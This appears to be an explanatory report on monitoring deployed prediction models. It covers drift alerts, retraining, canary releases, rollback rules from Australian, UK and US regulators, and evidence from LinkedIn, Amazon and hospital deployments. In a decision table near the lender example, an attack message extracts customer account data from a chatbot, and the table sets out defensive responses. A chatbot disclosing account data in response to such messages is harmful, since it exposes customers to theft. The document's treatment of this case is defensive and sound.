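When a reading crosses its threshold, the lender can carry on, escalate, retrain or roll back. Escalating means passing the finding to someone with the authority to investigate or intervene, and rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model or system. Most of the rules governments have published about these choices specify who decides rather than which option to choose.

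### What official rules require

In Statement 37, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies to write their alert rules in advance. The rules should define severity levels (such as major, minor and warning), the threshold or unusual pattern that triggers each one, and who receives the alert and how. Agencies should also draw up a decision matrix, a table that shows which part of the system needs an update, since that part may not be the model. If a chatbot quotes last year's fees, for example, the documents it looks things up in are probably out of date, and retraining the language model would not correct them. Each agency sets its own thresholds and matrix, so two agencies could both follow the advice and respond to the same alert in opposite ways.

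*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, supplies many of these missing details. It is a reference model, not a law, though it words its rules as obligations. It sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. A tool for searching internal documents is R1, a drafting assistant for staff is R2, a system that prioritises benefit claims is R3, and one whose decisions have legal or safety consequences is R4. Five kinds of change trigger a review, and the system's tier determines how thorough the review must be.

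| What changes | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or settings | Colleague reviews and logs it | Review, plus tests that old functions still work | Change board and canary release | As R3, plus a rollback rehearsal |
| Retraining | Compare with baseline | Rerun the evaluation | Full re-evaluation and expert review | Independent re-validation |
| New version of own model | Log the change | Rerun the evaluation | Canary release at 5%, 25%, then 100% of traffic | Quarterly re-certification |
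| Supplier's model | Notify the owner | Test for lost functions and new bias | Pause and revalidate | Halt until the senior owner signs off |
| Documents the system consults | Spot-check | Compare rate of unsupported claims with baseline | Expert panel and factual tests | Expert and independent tests |

A canary release checks a new version by sending it a small share of the traffic before full release. The supplier row would matter most for a chatbot like the lender's, because an outside company can change the language model at any time. The table requires an R1 team only to notify the owner of a supplier's change, which is not quite consistent with the document's presumption that a service in any tier pauses after such a change until revalidation is complete.

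CDDO also sets minimum scores. Accuracy on a fixed test set must reach 70%, 85%, 92% or 95%, depending on the tier, and the accuracy gap between protected groups may not exceed 15, 10, 5 or 3 percentage points. A service that falls below its minimum must pause. Other triggers for a pause include a drift alert that goes without action for more than one monitoring cycle and a fairness gap that widens over two cycles. The service or product owner is accountable for monitoring and incidents, while the engineers on call do the work. Departments can choose stricter minimums but need a governance board's approval for looser ones.

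Fixed floors make the decision easier but ignore sampling error. Suppose an R4 service is 95% accurate for both of two groups, and the team tests 200 cases from each. About one time in seven, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3 points, and the service will have to pause for no reason. The R4 accuracy floor requires teams to report a confidence interval, but the parity floor does not.

US bank regulators loosened their rules in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The bulletin rescinds the OCC's 2011 guidance on model risk, its handbook on the subject, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin that warned banks about misusing credit scores. A Federal Reserve letter withdraws its own 2011 and 2021 equivalents.

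Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, each bank sets its own performance thresholds. If results stay outside them, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". Recalibration rescales a model's probabilities, which may be enough when the model still ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates everyone's risk. Redevelopment means rebuilding the model. The bank can also apply an overlay, a correction to the model's output, such as adding one percentage point to every estimate during a recession. The guidance does not list rollback as an option.

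The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC, banks will not face supervisory criticism for not complying, although a footnote in the guidance allows action over unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), so it covers the lender's loan model but not its chatbot.

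In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess such systems. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists considerations that include whether a bank can suspend an AI system, reverse harmful actions and reconstruct what the system did. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, under the framework, a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes with its prompts or its supplier's updates. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank still has to decide for itself when to switch its chatbot off. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the framework's four example risk tiers come without a mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls.

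### When retraining pays for itself

Under the Australian statement, agencies should consider costs and delays when they choose a response, but it gives no method for doing so. The simplest method is a break-even calculation. Retraining takes computing and staff time, and the new model needs testing. Suppose retraining and testing cost the lender as much as 500 wrong predictions, and drift adds 20 wrong predictions a week. If the new model would eliminate all 20, the gain must last more than 500 ÷ 20 = 25 weeks for retraining to be worthwhile.

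If the new model eliminates only 12 of the 20 weekly errors, the break-even point moves to 42 weeks. If it eliminates all 20 but the drift comes from an advertising campaign that ends after eight weeks, retraining prevents 160 errors and causes 500. The lender also has to estimate how much money each type of error loses, because lending to someone who defaults usually costs far more than turning away someone who would have repaid.

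A rule that automatically retrains a model when drift passes a threshold does not account for the cost and benefit of retraining. Jin and colleagues designed a system that retrains a model when a trigger fires, then evaluates and deploys the new version without human intervention. They measured how quickly users could set up the system and how accurately it detected drift, but not whether retraining recovered its cost.

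Their trigger also uses the wrong probability. It fires when the probability of seeing the observed fall in performance, if the model needs retraining, exceeds 0.7. It should use the probability that the model needs retraining, given that fall. They give a formula for this but don't use it in the trigger. Suppose a model needs retraining in 5% of weeks, and a certain fall appears in 80% of those weeks and 20% of the others. The trigger fires because 80% is above 70%, but the chance that the model needs retraining is only 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

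### A policy with three responses

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more careful policy, which they call RAR, for retrain, alert and rollback. They scored it by its net utility:

net utility = correct predictions − (*C*r × retrains) − (*C*a × alerts) − (*C*b × rollbacks).

Each retrain, alert and rollback carries a penalty measured in wrong predictions. By default, the penalty for an alert is 5% of the penalty for a retrain, because someone has to read the alert, and the penalty for a rollback is 20%. Suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions and gets 90,000 right, with 10 retrains, 40 alerts and 3 rollbacks. If the penalty for a retrain is 100 wrong predictions, the model's net utility is 90,000 − 1,000 − 200 − 60 = 88,740. RAR doesn't use these penalties to make decisions. The researchers apply them afterwards, so they can score the same run with different penalties.

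RAR retrains only when three conditions hold together:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window holds up to 2,700 cases, all from after the estimated start of the drift.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

To measure the fall, the software compares the latest 500 labelled cases with 1,000 cases from before the drift. The older set ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift. Detectors take time to accumulate evidence, so without this gap the older set could include some drifted cases and make the fall look smaller than it was.

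When the detector raises an alarm, RAR sends an alert and keeps the current model if labels are scarce or the loss of accuracy is small. It also sends an alert if accuracy dips or the inputs look odd without a drift alarm. If enough labels arrive while the alarm is still active, RAR rechecks the conditions for retraining.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. It first handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. If it passes, it handles all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs silently for comparison. RAR rolls back if the new model's accuracy is more than 3 points below the old one's, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted for a sustained period. It also rolls back if labels don't arrive within a time limit.

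It is hard to check a new model before its labels arrive. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on almost every case, so frequent disagreement alone doesn't justify a rollback. RAR therefore also checks whether the new model has started to give everyone the same answer while the old model's answers still vary.

To replace the old model permanently, the new one has to do measurably better in the second stage. Only cases that exactly one of the two models got right count towards this. If the new model alone was right in *a* cases and the old model alone in *b*, the software calculates

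*z* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ √(*a* + *b*)

and promotes the new model if *z* is at least 1. With 56 against 44, *z* is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 and the new model stays. With 54 against 46, *z* is 0.8 and the old one returns. This is a lenient test, since a new model that is no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining for a while to avoid repeating the same mistake. If the new model performed badly, the block lasts 1,500 cases, but RAR can lift it early if accuracy falls severely, labels are available and the inputs are clean. If the inputs were corrupted, the block lasts up to 5,000 cases and ends early only after 200 clean cases in a row, even if accuracy falls. The check for corruption needs no labels, so it works immediately even when outcomes take months to arrive.

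### How the policy performed

The researchers used 13 data streams, each a long series of cases in a fixed order. Eight were public data sets on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays, forest cover and insects. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corrupted inputs to some of those eight. Labels arrived 800 cases late.

RAR was compared with six simpler policies. The first never retrained, the second retrained every 2,700 cases, and the third retrained at every drift alarm. The fourth added the two-stage canary to alarm-triggered retraining, and the fifth only sent alerts. The sixth used a version of the break-even rule. At each alarm, it multiplied the estimated loss of accuracy by the number of cases expected before the next alarm, and retrained only if the result was at least the penalty for retraining, measured in errors. For example, a loss of 5 points over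 10,000 cases would justify retraining if the penalty were 500 errors.

The main hypothesis, that RAR would beat every policy without its full set of responses in most combinations of stream and penalty, was not supported. When a retrain carried the same penalty as one error, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every alarm had or tied for the best score on every stream, and RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three of the 13. This is unsurprising, because 200 retrains over half a million predictions would then add the same penalty as 200 errors.

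RAR did better on some streams when costs were higher. On four of them, it beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining, all within the same limited range of costs.

| Stream | Cost of a retrain, in errors, at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corrupted inputs followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
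| Electricity, with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

At costs below these ranges, retraining more often gave better results, and at costs above them, not retraining did. The lender's cost of 500 errors falls inside all four ranges. But the four streams come from only two underlying data sets, so they provide weaker support than four independent data sets would. On four other streams RAR had no such range, and on the remaining five the start or end of the range varied between repeated runs.

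RAR did less well against the break-even policy, which beat it on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain counted as up to 10 errors. When a retrain counted as 1,000 errors, the break-even policy won on seven streams and RAR on five. The break-even policy did worst on the two forest streams, where it almost stopped retraining and accuracy fell to 42.5% and 25.4%. Part of the problem was its forecast of how long each gain would last. The lender's 25-week estimate carries the same risk, since underestimating how long the drift will last can lead the lender to skip a worthwhile update.

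RAR also needs enough time between changes to wait for labels, collect training data and complete both canary stages, which takes at least 6,390 cases with the study's settings. When conditions changed again sooner, RAR usually did no better than alarm-triggered retraining, and sometimes did worse. The researchers predicted this, but they could check it on only seven streams, and one of the favourable results reversed when they used a different kind of model.

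The canary release usually lowered scores when the penalty for retraining was small. With each retrain penalized as much as one error, removing the canary from RAR raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other. This also removed rollbacks, because RAR can roll back only during a canary release. Adding the canary to alarm-triggered retraining also lowered the score on 11 streams. The canary rejected many new models that would have been improvements.

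The result could reverse if retraining were penalized more heavily. On the forest stream, RAR retrained about 61 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the canary reduced RAR's score by 14,242. Since the canary prevented about 38 retrains per run, it would break even on that stream if each retrain counted as about 370 errors, ignoring penalties for alerts and rollbacks.

An operator might still want a canary as protection against a rare disaster, which an average score would hardly reflect. The study's evidence for this is mixed, since adding a canary to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the largest temporary fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams. The study also counted every error equally, whereas a bank may care much more about a new model that approves thousands of bad loans than about missing many small improvements.

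RAR avoided many doubtful retrains. On the electricity stream with added abrupt drift, it retrained twice per run before the added drift began, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of those 17 may have been justified, because the original electricity data contained real drift. However, RAR had a lower overall score on most of the streams with added drift or corruption.

The separate blocks after a rollback had no measurable benefit in the planned test, because no block was active when the new drift arrived. The researchers then built a stream in which drift arrived when a block could still be active. A fixed block lasted through the start of the drift in all 30 runs, while RAR's ended in time and its accuracy was 4.5 points higher. This shows that the design can help, but not how often this timing occurs in practice.

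Operators should test the study's settings on their own data before adopting them. Sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% raised RAR's score by 12,384 on one corrupted stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another. Of 21 changes to the settings, 10 had opposite effects on two groups of streams. All 13 streams involved sorting table-like records into categories, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

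### Retraining under a budget

Other researchers give the operator a fixed budget for retraining instead of a price for each retraining run. Sadeghian and colleagues describe two recent examples. Beytur and colleagues (2025) study how to divide resources between training and deployment when drift is sudden, and Dasari (2026) compares retraining policies under limits on budget and delay. Neither includes alerts or rollbacks as possible responses.

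A limited retraining budget can change whether the lender should retrain now. Suppose the lender has one retrain left this year. The current drift will cause 600 errors by December, and retraining breaks even at 500 errors, so it would otherwise be worthwhile. But if the lender expects interest rates to rise in the autumn and cause 2,000 errors, it should save the retrain for then.

The closest work to RAR is Drift2Act, by Lamaakal and colleagues (2026). It calculates an upper limit on the model's risk that remains valid however often the operator checks it. It uses that limit and the evidence of drift to choose among actions ranging from recalibration to retraining and rollback, within a budget and with waiting periods between actions. Unlike RAR, it has no canary stage for new models. RAR makes no comparable guarantee about risk, and its rollback margin is a rule of thumb rather than a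 calibrated statistical test. Sadeghian and colleagues did not include Drift2Act among their six baselines, so their study does not show which works better.

### Why corrupted data calls for a different response

A model retrained on corrupted data learns the error, and the damage can outlast the fault that caused it.

Suppose the credit bureau that switches from months to years covers half of the lender's applicants. As before, 24% of applicants have short histories and an 8% chance of default, and the rest have long histories and a 3% chance. The faulty reports make half of the applicants with long histories, or 38% of all applicants, appear to have short ones. Applicants who appear to have short histories now make up 62% of the total, and their true default rate is (24 × 8% + 38 × 3%) ÷ 62 = 4.9%.

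If nobody notices the reporting error until those loans have outcomes, a retrained model will learn to predict a 4.9% default rate for that whole group. Its predictions match actual defaults on average, so the scorecard shows a pass. When the bureau goes back to reporting in months, the model still predicts 4.9% for people with short histories, although 8% of them will default. Actual defaults across all applicants are then 1.21 times the predicted number, outside the lender's target range of 0.90 to 1.10. Because of label delay, the lender may not find out for another year. The old model would have been correct again as soon as the bureau fixed its reports.

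Automatic checks may miss subtle data corruption. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a combination of changed units in some records and a few missing values, which they designed to evade RAR's input check. The check caught only 0.5% of the corrupted records, compared with 99.9% when they replaced the inputs with random values.

In their tests, however, the policies that retrained freely beat RAR on both corrupted streams. With the subtle corruption, RAR scored 25,819 below alarm-triggered retraining, even though in 22 of 30 runs it rolled back after the corruption began. RAR was also 28,735 behind on the same flight data without added corruption, so most of the gap probably has another cause. One likely cause is that RAR trains on fewer labelled cases. The result therefore does not show that retraining on corrupted data is safe. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so no policy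 was tested on a feed that returned to normal.

The lender should compare a sample of recent records with their original sources before retraining the model, because correcting the bureau's figures costs much less than building a new model on bad data.

### How label delay changes the choice

Label delay postpones the benefits of retraining, and a canary release can postpone them further. For example, a lender using a two-stage canary release may have to wait for outcomes three times, first to train the new model and then to evaluate it at each stage.

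The lender makes about 1,385 loans a week. The table below applies the study's settings to its example, counting retraining as equal to 500 errors and drift as adding 20 errors a week. The table assumes that the new model eliminates all the extra errors and that the drift alarm comes before the training labels are ready. The middle row uses an early warning sign, such as a missed payment within 13 weeks, instead of the full twelve-month outcome.

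| Label delay | Drift must last, without a canary | Drift must last, with a canary | Canary finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 weeks | 27 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 51 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 78 weeks | 121 weeks | 159 weeks |

With a 52-week delay, the lender cannot start training until week 53. The new model then handles a fifth of the loans for about a year, and all of them for another year before the final comparison. By that stage the canary offers little protection, because any serious mistake has already affected a year's worth of loans. RAR would probably hit its time limit and restore the old model.

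Retraining is therefore a slow response for the loan model. The lender can recalibrate the model or apply an overlay much sooner, using early missed payments as evidence. It can also test a new version on old loans with known outcomes, though those borrowers may differ from today's applicants. A short live canary can still catch technical faults, as Uber's does, because these faults show up without labels.

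With the chatbot, staff can check answers against policy on the same day. The lender could send 5% of conversations to a new version in the morning, read a few hundred answers and, if necessary, withdraw it by evening. Faster labels do not make every retrain worthwhile, though. In the study, removing the label delay lowered RAR's average score on two of the insect streams.

### A written rule for the lender

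The lender could combine these points in a decision matrix of the kind the Australian statement recommends.

| Finding | First response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults rise and the records are correct | Escalate to the head of lending, who decides whether to accept these customers | Recalibrate if early missed payments exceed expectations |
| A credit bureau has changed its units | Pause automatic decisions on its reports, correct the data and score applicants again | Retrain only if the model performs badly on corrected data |
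| Defaults exceed predictions but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate | Retrain if the ranking gets worse and the expected gain exceeds the cost |
| A new version causes failed requests or long delays | Roll back automatically | Escalate if the old version has the same fault |
| The chatbot promises a free payment holiday | Correct its instructions or documents, and contact the customer | Roll back if the problem began with the latest version |
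| An attack message extracts account data | Cut off the chatbot's access to accounts and escalate to the security team | Restore access only after a fix passes the attack tests |

The last row applies even without evidence of drift or customer harm. The lender's chatbot, with 97.5% of its answers correct, would meet even the UK document's highest accuracy floor. But CDDO treats an unaddressed risk of data theft as unacceptable whatever the accuracy. Rolling back would help only if the earlier version resists the same attacks, so the lender should run its 200 attack messages on that version first.

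Rolling back the loan model has a similar limitation. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback can quietly restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. The lender should record those faults with each saved version, so that the engineer on duty knows which problems will return. Before automating retraining, it should also make sure it keeps old versions in a form it can redeploy.

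## Evidence from deployed prediction models

The best evidence on whether monitoring works would come from live systems, but little such evidence exists. Naveed and colleagues collected 94 sources on monitoring machine learning in production for a review dated November 2026. Of these, 78 present an approach or a tool, and only nine of the 78 report an evaluation in a live system.

| Evidence offered | Academic publications | Grey literature | Total |
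|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of use, no formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Grey literature here is mostly tool websites and preprints. The other 16 sources study practitioners and have no tool to evaluate.

The shortage of evaluations is more striking because the 45 sources without one describe tools that are supposedly already in use. The researchers excluded any approach that practitioners had neither built nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 7,186 records. Screening left 60, and following citations added 34.

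The table counts kinds of evidence and does not report results. The researchers did not score the quality of the evaluations, and two of them each extracted data from half the sources, so they could have classified borderline cases differently. The researchers also excluded websites whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, so some commercial tools are missing.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) had a broader scope and analysed 136 studies, 100 of them formal publications. The 2026 review, which is limited to production systems, includes 37. The two searches differed in other ways, but the difference in numbers suggests that much academic work on monitoring stops before deployment.

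### Which parts of a system the sources cover

The 2026 review divides a production system into five layers. In the lender's case, *preprocessing* includes the credit bureau's feed, and *inference* is the calculation of each applicant's probability of default. *Serving infrastructure* consists of the computers and networks that run the model. The *application and business* layer covers the decision to lend and the resulting profit or loss. The *agentic* layer covers planning and tool use in systems built on generative AI.

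No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. But four is the most that anyone could monitor in a prediction model such as a loan model, which has no agentic layer. Coverage can also overstate how well the tools work. Five of the eight sources describe commercial products, and a product counts as covering a layer if it has features for it, even if it has never found a fault there. One of the five, Superwise, reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, which is evidence of heavy use but not of accuracy.

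Gaps between layers matter most when someone has to find the cause of a problem. The credit bureau's change of units is a preprocessing fault, but an engineer whose tools monitor only inference sees just a higher predicted default rate.

Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitored concept drift, the fewest for any property, and they cite both as tests on data sets. The count depends on how they sorted the sources. They recorded predictive performance as a separate property, and an operator with labels would usually notice concept drift through a fall in performance. Amazon claims that its monitoring service, which is among the 94 sources, can detect concept drift, but the service is not one of the two. A fairer reading is that few sources test for concept drift itself, and that those which track accuracy can catch some of it once labels arrive.

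### Monitoring at LinkedIn

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitoring system that LinkedIn had by then run on most of its live models for over a year. Every day the system calculates the mean, spread and quantiles of each input and of the model's scores. It also calculates each input's coverage, the share of values that are neither missing nor set to a default such as zero. A sudden fall in coverage often means that a data feed has broken.

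A neural network forecasts each statistic from its recent history and the day of the week, with an upper and a lower bound. A second stage classifies the actual value as normal or anomalous. The software uses the model's traffic and the input's importance to filter out minor anomalies, then combines the rest into one report for the team that owns the model. Engineers may respond, for example, by repairing the feed or retraining the model.

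This design addresses two problems from earlier sections. Grouping the anomalies keeps a team from getting thirty alerts about one broken feed, and the filter uses importance as well as statistical significance. But the forecast needs 14 days of history for recently launched models and 28 days for older ones, so it can't detect anomalies in a new model's first two weeks. It may also miss slow drift, because an input that rises by 0.2% a day would look normal against the previous 28 days, even though it would double within a year.

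Xu and colleagues summarise the outcome as "several model issues" whose repair later led to significant gains in business metrics. This is useful evidence that the system found real faults, but it gives neither a detection rate, which would require the number of faults that occurred, nor a false-alarm rate, which would require the number of alerts that teams investigated without finding a fault.

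The researchers also compared AlerTiger with other detectors on LinkedIn's production data and found it more accurate. They trained it on examples that model owners and specialists had labelled using a definition of an anomalous pattern. Good agreement with those labels shows that the software recognises the patterns people wanted it to flag, but not whether each pattern harmed the model's predictions.

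### What a precision of 60% means

*Health Assurance* (2023) describes another monitoring platform, which covers more than 250 models in 11 areas of AI and detects anomalies with an average precision of 60%. Precision is the share of flagged anomalies that are real, so about 40 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how the team has to respond to each flag. A team might accept this many false alarms if each one means spending five minutes checking a chart, but not if each one means pausing lending.

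Precision also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. If 1.6% of days have a fault, about 60% of its alerts are correct. If the company improves its data feeds and faults fall to 0.5% of days, precision drops to 31%, although the detector is as good as before. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' detectors.

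Precision also does not measure how many faults the platform missed. To estimate that, reviewers have to check days without alerts. Suppose 250 models run for 30 days, which makes 7,500 model-days, and the platform flags 100 of them, 60 correctly. Reviewers then check a random sample of 200 of the 7,400 unflagged model-days and find two faults. At that rate, the platform missed an estimated 74 faults and caught 60 of 134, or about 45%.

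The estimate is rough because the sample contains only two faults. The 95% range for the number of missed faults is about 9 to 264, and the share caught could be anywhere from 19% to 87%. Even so, two hundred checks would let the operator estimate how many faults the alerts miss, which the operator could not do by investigating any number of alerts.

### Amazon's monitoring service

SageMaker Model Monitor is a service that Amazon sells to companies running models on its cloud. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the service monitors the quality of incoming data, the accuracy of predictions once labels arrive, differences between groups of people, and feature attribution, which is how much each input influences the predictions. Amazon launched it in December 2019 with data monitoring only and added the last two a year later. Customers include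 banks, carmakers, retailers and telecoms companies.

Feature attribution is attractive because it needs no labels. The service ranks the inputs by their influence in the training data and again in live data, then calculates a score that is 1 when the rankings match. It raises an alert when the score falls below 0.9. The score gives the most weight to the top of the ranking by dividing each input's influence by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is the input's position.

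Suppose income has an influence of 0.5 in the lender's training data, existing debt 0.3 and length of credit history 0.2. In live data, debt has overtaken income. The calculation is

- live order: 0.3 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 1.585 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.715
- training order: 0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.3 ÷ 1.585 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.789
- score: 0.715 ÷ 0.789 = 0.906

The two most important inputs have swapped ranks, but the service raises no alert, so the default threshold may be too lenient for a model with only a few inputs.

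Although the paper was written after more than two years of live use, it does not measure real faults. Among other things, it measures the load on customers' systems. Recording the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1%, which matters to an operator who fears that monitoring will slow the model down.

Another study simulated retraining. It used a model with a single input, and the true relation between input and outcome shifted after every 100 cases. Retraining in response to increased error balanced accuracy and cost better than retraining at regular intervals. But each retrain in the simulation instantly gave the model the correct new relation. Real retraining relies on limited and late data, which causes much of the difficulty described in the previous section.

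The third is a test of alerts for bias on a public data set, where the gap between two groups was 19.9 percentage points. The researchers set permitted ranges that just included this gap or excluded it by a moderate or large margin. They ran the check 100 times at each sample size. With about 2,000 cases, the check was almost always right, except when it used only five rounds of resampling and the gap was within the permitted range. With about 200 cases, it was right more than 80% of the time when the gap was within the range or far outside it, and slightly less often when the gap was moderately outside.

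Amazon then chose 200 cases and five rounds as its settings. The test deliberately used a permitted gap close to the limit, so many customers would see fewer errors. But if a customer with a gap that close had a false-alarm rate of, say, 15% and ran the check every hour, it would get three or four false alarms a day.

The paper also describes faults at two financial companies. In one example, a lender made the age field on its application form optional, and the service alerted the people who maintained the model. In the other, a model trained when interest rates were higher rejected too many applicants after rates fell, and its accuracy score diverged from the baseline. Nigenda and colleagues introduce both as examples to "consider", so it is unclear whether they happened to real customers. The examples illustrate what the service is for, but they can't show how often it succeeds.

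The paper's evidence from customers is about how they use the product. Almost half rely on a feature that lets them reformat data before or after the analysis, because the service could not interpret their live data as it was. Among customers whose models don't fit the standard table format, only one in three build their own analysis. An operator evaluating such a service should therefore check early whether it can read the operator's data.

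### Hospitals, where outcomes can be checked

Hospitals can provide a stricter test, because they record what happens to patients whether or not a model predicted it. The 2026 review cites only one source with an evaluation in healthcare. It also mentions a scoping review by Andersen and colleagues (2024), which found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of clinical AI.

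Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offered US hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

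A drift monitor might have shown nothing wrong, because there is no change to detect if a model has performed badly since its first day in a hospital. Scores would arrive on time, the share of patients flagged could stay steady, and the dashboard would look normal. Only comparing the model's predictions with local outcomes could reveal the poor performance. An operator who buys a model should make that comparison before choosing live data as the baseline.

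*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested three methods of detecting drift in chest X-rays, using drift from both the arrival of Covid-19 and artificial changes. It found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its data had drifted, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

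In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted patient deaths. They found that updating the model when a monitor detected drift improved its performance during the pandemic.

Both studies replayed old records, as Williams and colleagues did in their Australian study of emergency admissions. This let the researchers check every prediction against an outcome, which few companies can do. But no doctor received an alert and no hospital had to decide whether to switch a model off, so the studies show what a monitor would have displayed but not how staff would have interpreted it.

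### When acting on a prediction changes the label

Replaying old records also avoids a problem with live monitoring. If staff act on a prediction and prevent the predicted event, the record shows a false alarm. Naveed and colleagues list labels removed by corrective action among the reasons operators lack reliable outcomes to test against.

Suppose a hospital model estimates a 30% risk of a dangerous complication for 1,000 patients and a 2% risk for another 9,000. Both estimates are correct under ordinary care. Nurses then give the high-risk group a treatment that prevents half of the complications.

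| | Ordinary care | High-risk patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Complications, high-risk group | 300 | 150 |
| Complications, low-risk group | 180 | 180 |
| Actual ÷ predicted complications | 480 ÷ 480 = 1.00 | 330 ÷ 480 = 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The model describes untreated risk as accurately as before, and it has helped to prevent 150 complications. Yet it would fail both measures on a scorecard like the lender's, and its scores would be worse the more effective the treatment was.

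Retraining the model on these records could then harm patients. The new model would predict a 15% risk for the high-risk group and would look well calibrated on the day it went live. But if the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, nurses would stop treating this group, and its risk would return to 30%.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If the lender charges applicants more when the model rates them as risky, the higher repayments may push some into default, so defaults match the prediction partly because of it. When the lender turns an applicant down, there is no repayment outcome to compare with the prediction.

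The first remedy is to record which patients received the treatment as well as their outcomes. The hospital can then at least see that complications fell among treated patients and not elsewhere. It can't simply assess the model on untreated patients, because nurses may have skipped those who looked well and would have done better than average anyway.

A hospital can also run a new model for a few months before showing anyone its predictions. The outcomes then reflect ordinary care, so the results can serve as a baseline. This works only once, because outcomes are no longer comparable with the baseline after staff start to act on the predictions. A later change in the patients could therefore go unnoticed.

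The cleanest solution is to leave a small random group to ordinary decisions. This would be unethical if it meant withholding a proven treatment, but a lender can do something similar by approving a few of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 120 of them at random, with a predicted default rate of 20%. If the prediction is right, it should expect 24 defaults, and the count would usually fall between about 15 and 33. A count of 40 would show that the model underestimates the risk of refused applicants. If 28 defaulted, the result would be inconclusive, and the lender would still lose money on the extra defaults. It would need several quarters of such loans to detect a moderate error.

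### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The often-repeated statistic that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela and colleagues combined 32 data sets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. They trained each model on past data, left it unchanged and measured its errors on later data. Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs.

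None of these models was a deployed product maintained by an operator. The experiment was meant to show how models age when nobody updates them, and it suits that purpose. It can't show what share of live models are deteriorating, because many operators retrain theirs and the 32 data sets are not a random sample of real-world applications.

The 128 pairs are also not independent, because four models trained on the same flight or weather records are exposed to the same changes and will often decline together. Counting each data set, rather than each pair, as one independent observation would double the margin of sampling error, though the choice of data sets creates more uncertainty than chance does.

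For an operator, the most important omission from the 91% figure is the size of the decline. The figure counts every pair in which quality declined, so a slight decline over several years counts as much as a collapse within a month. For its break-even calculation, the lender needs the number of extra errors per week, which can't be worked out from this percentage. Whether a model counts as degraded also depends on the measure used. The Australian hospital model would count as stable by its AUC but badly degraded by its forecast of beds.

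The study gives operators good reason not to assume that a model will stay as accurate as it was at launch, but it doesn't provide a schedule for retraining.

### Judging monitors without a comparison group

LinkedIn reported that business metrics rose after engineers fixed the faults, but the metrics might have recovered without the fixes. The same uncertainty applies to most evidence from live systems.

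A model's readings sometimes improve after an alert even if nobody does anything. Alerts tend to go off when a reading is unusually bad, and the next reading is likely to be better. If a stable model's weekly error varies only by chance and the operator investigates the worst 5% of weeks, almost every investigation will appear to succeed. Seasonal changes and unrelated improvements to a product can have the same effect.

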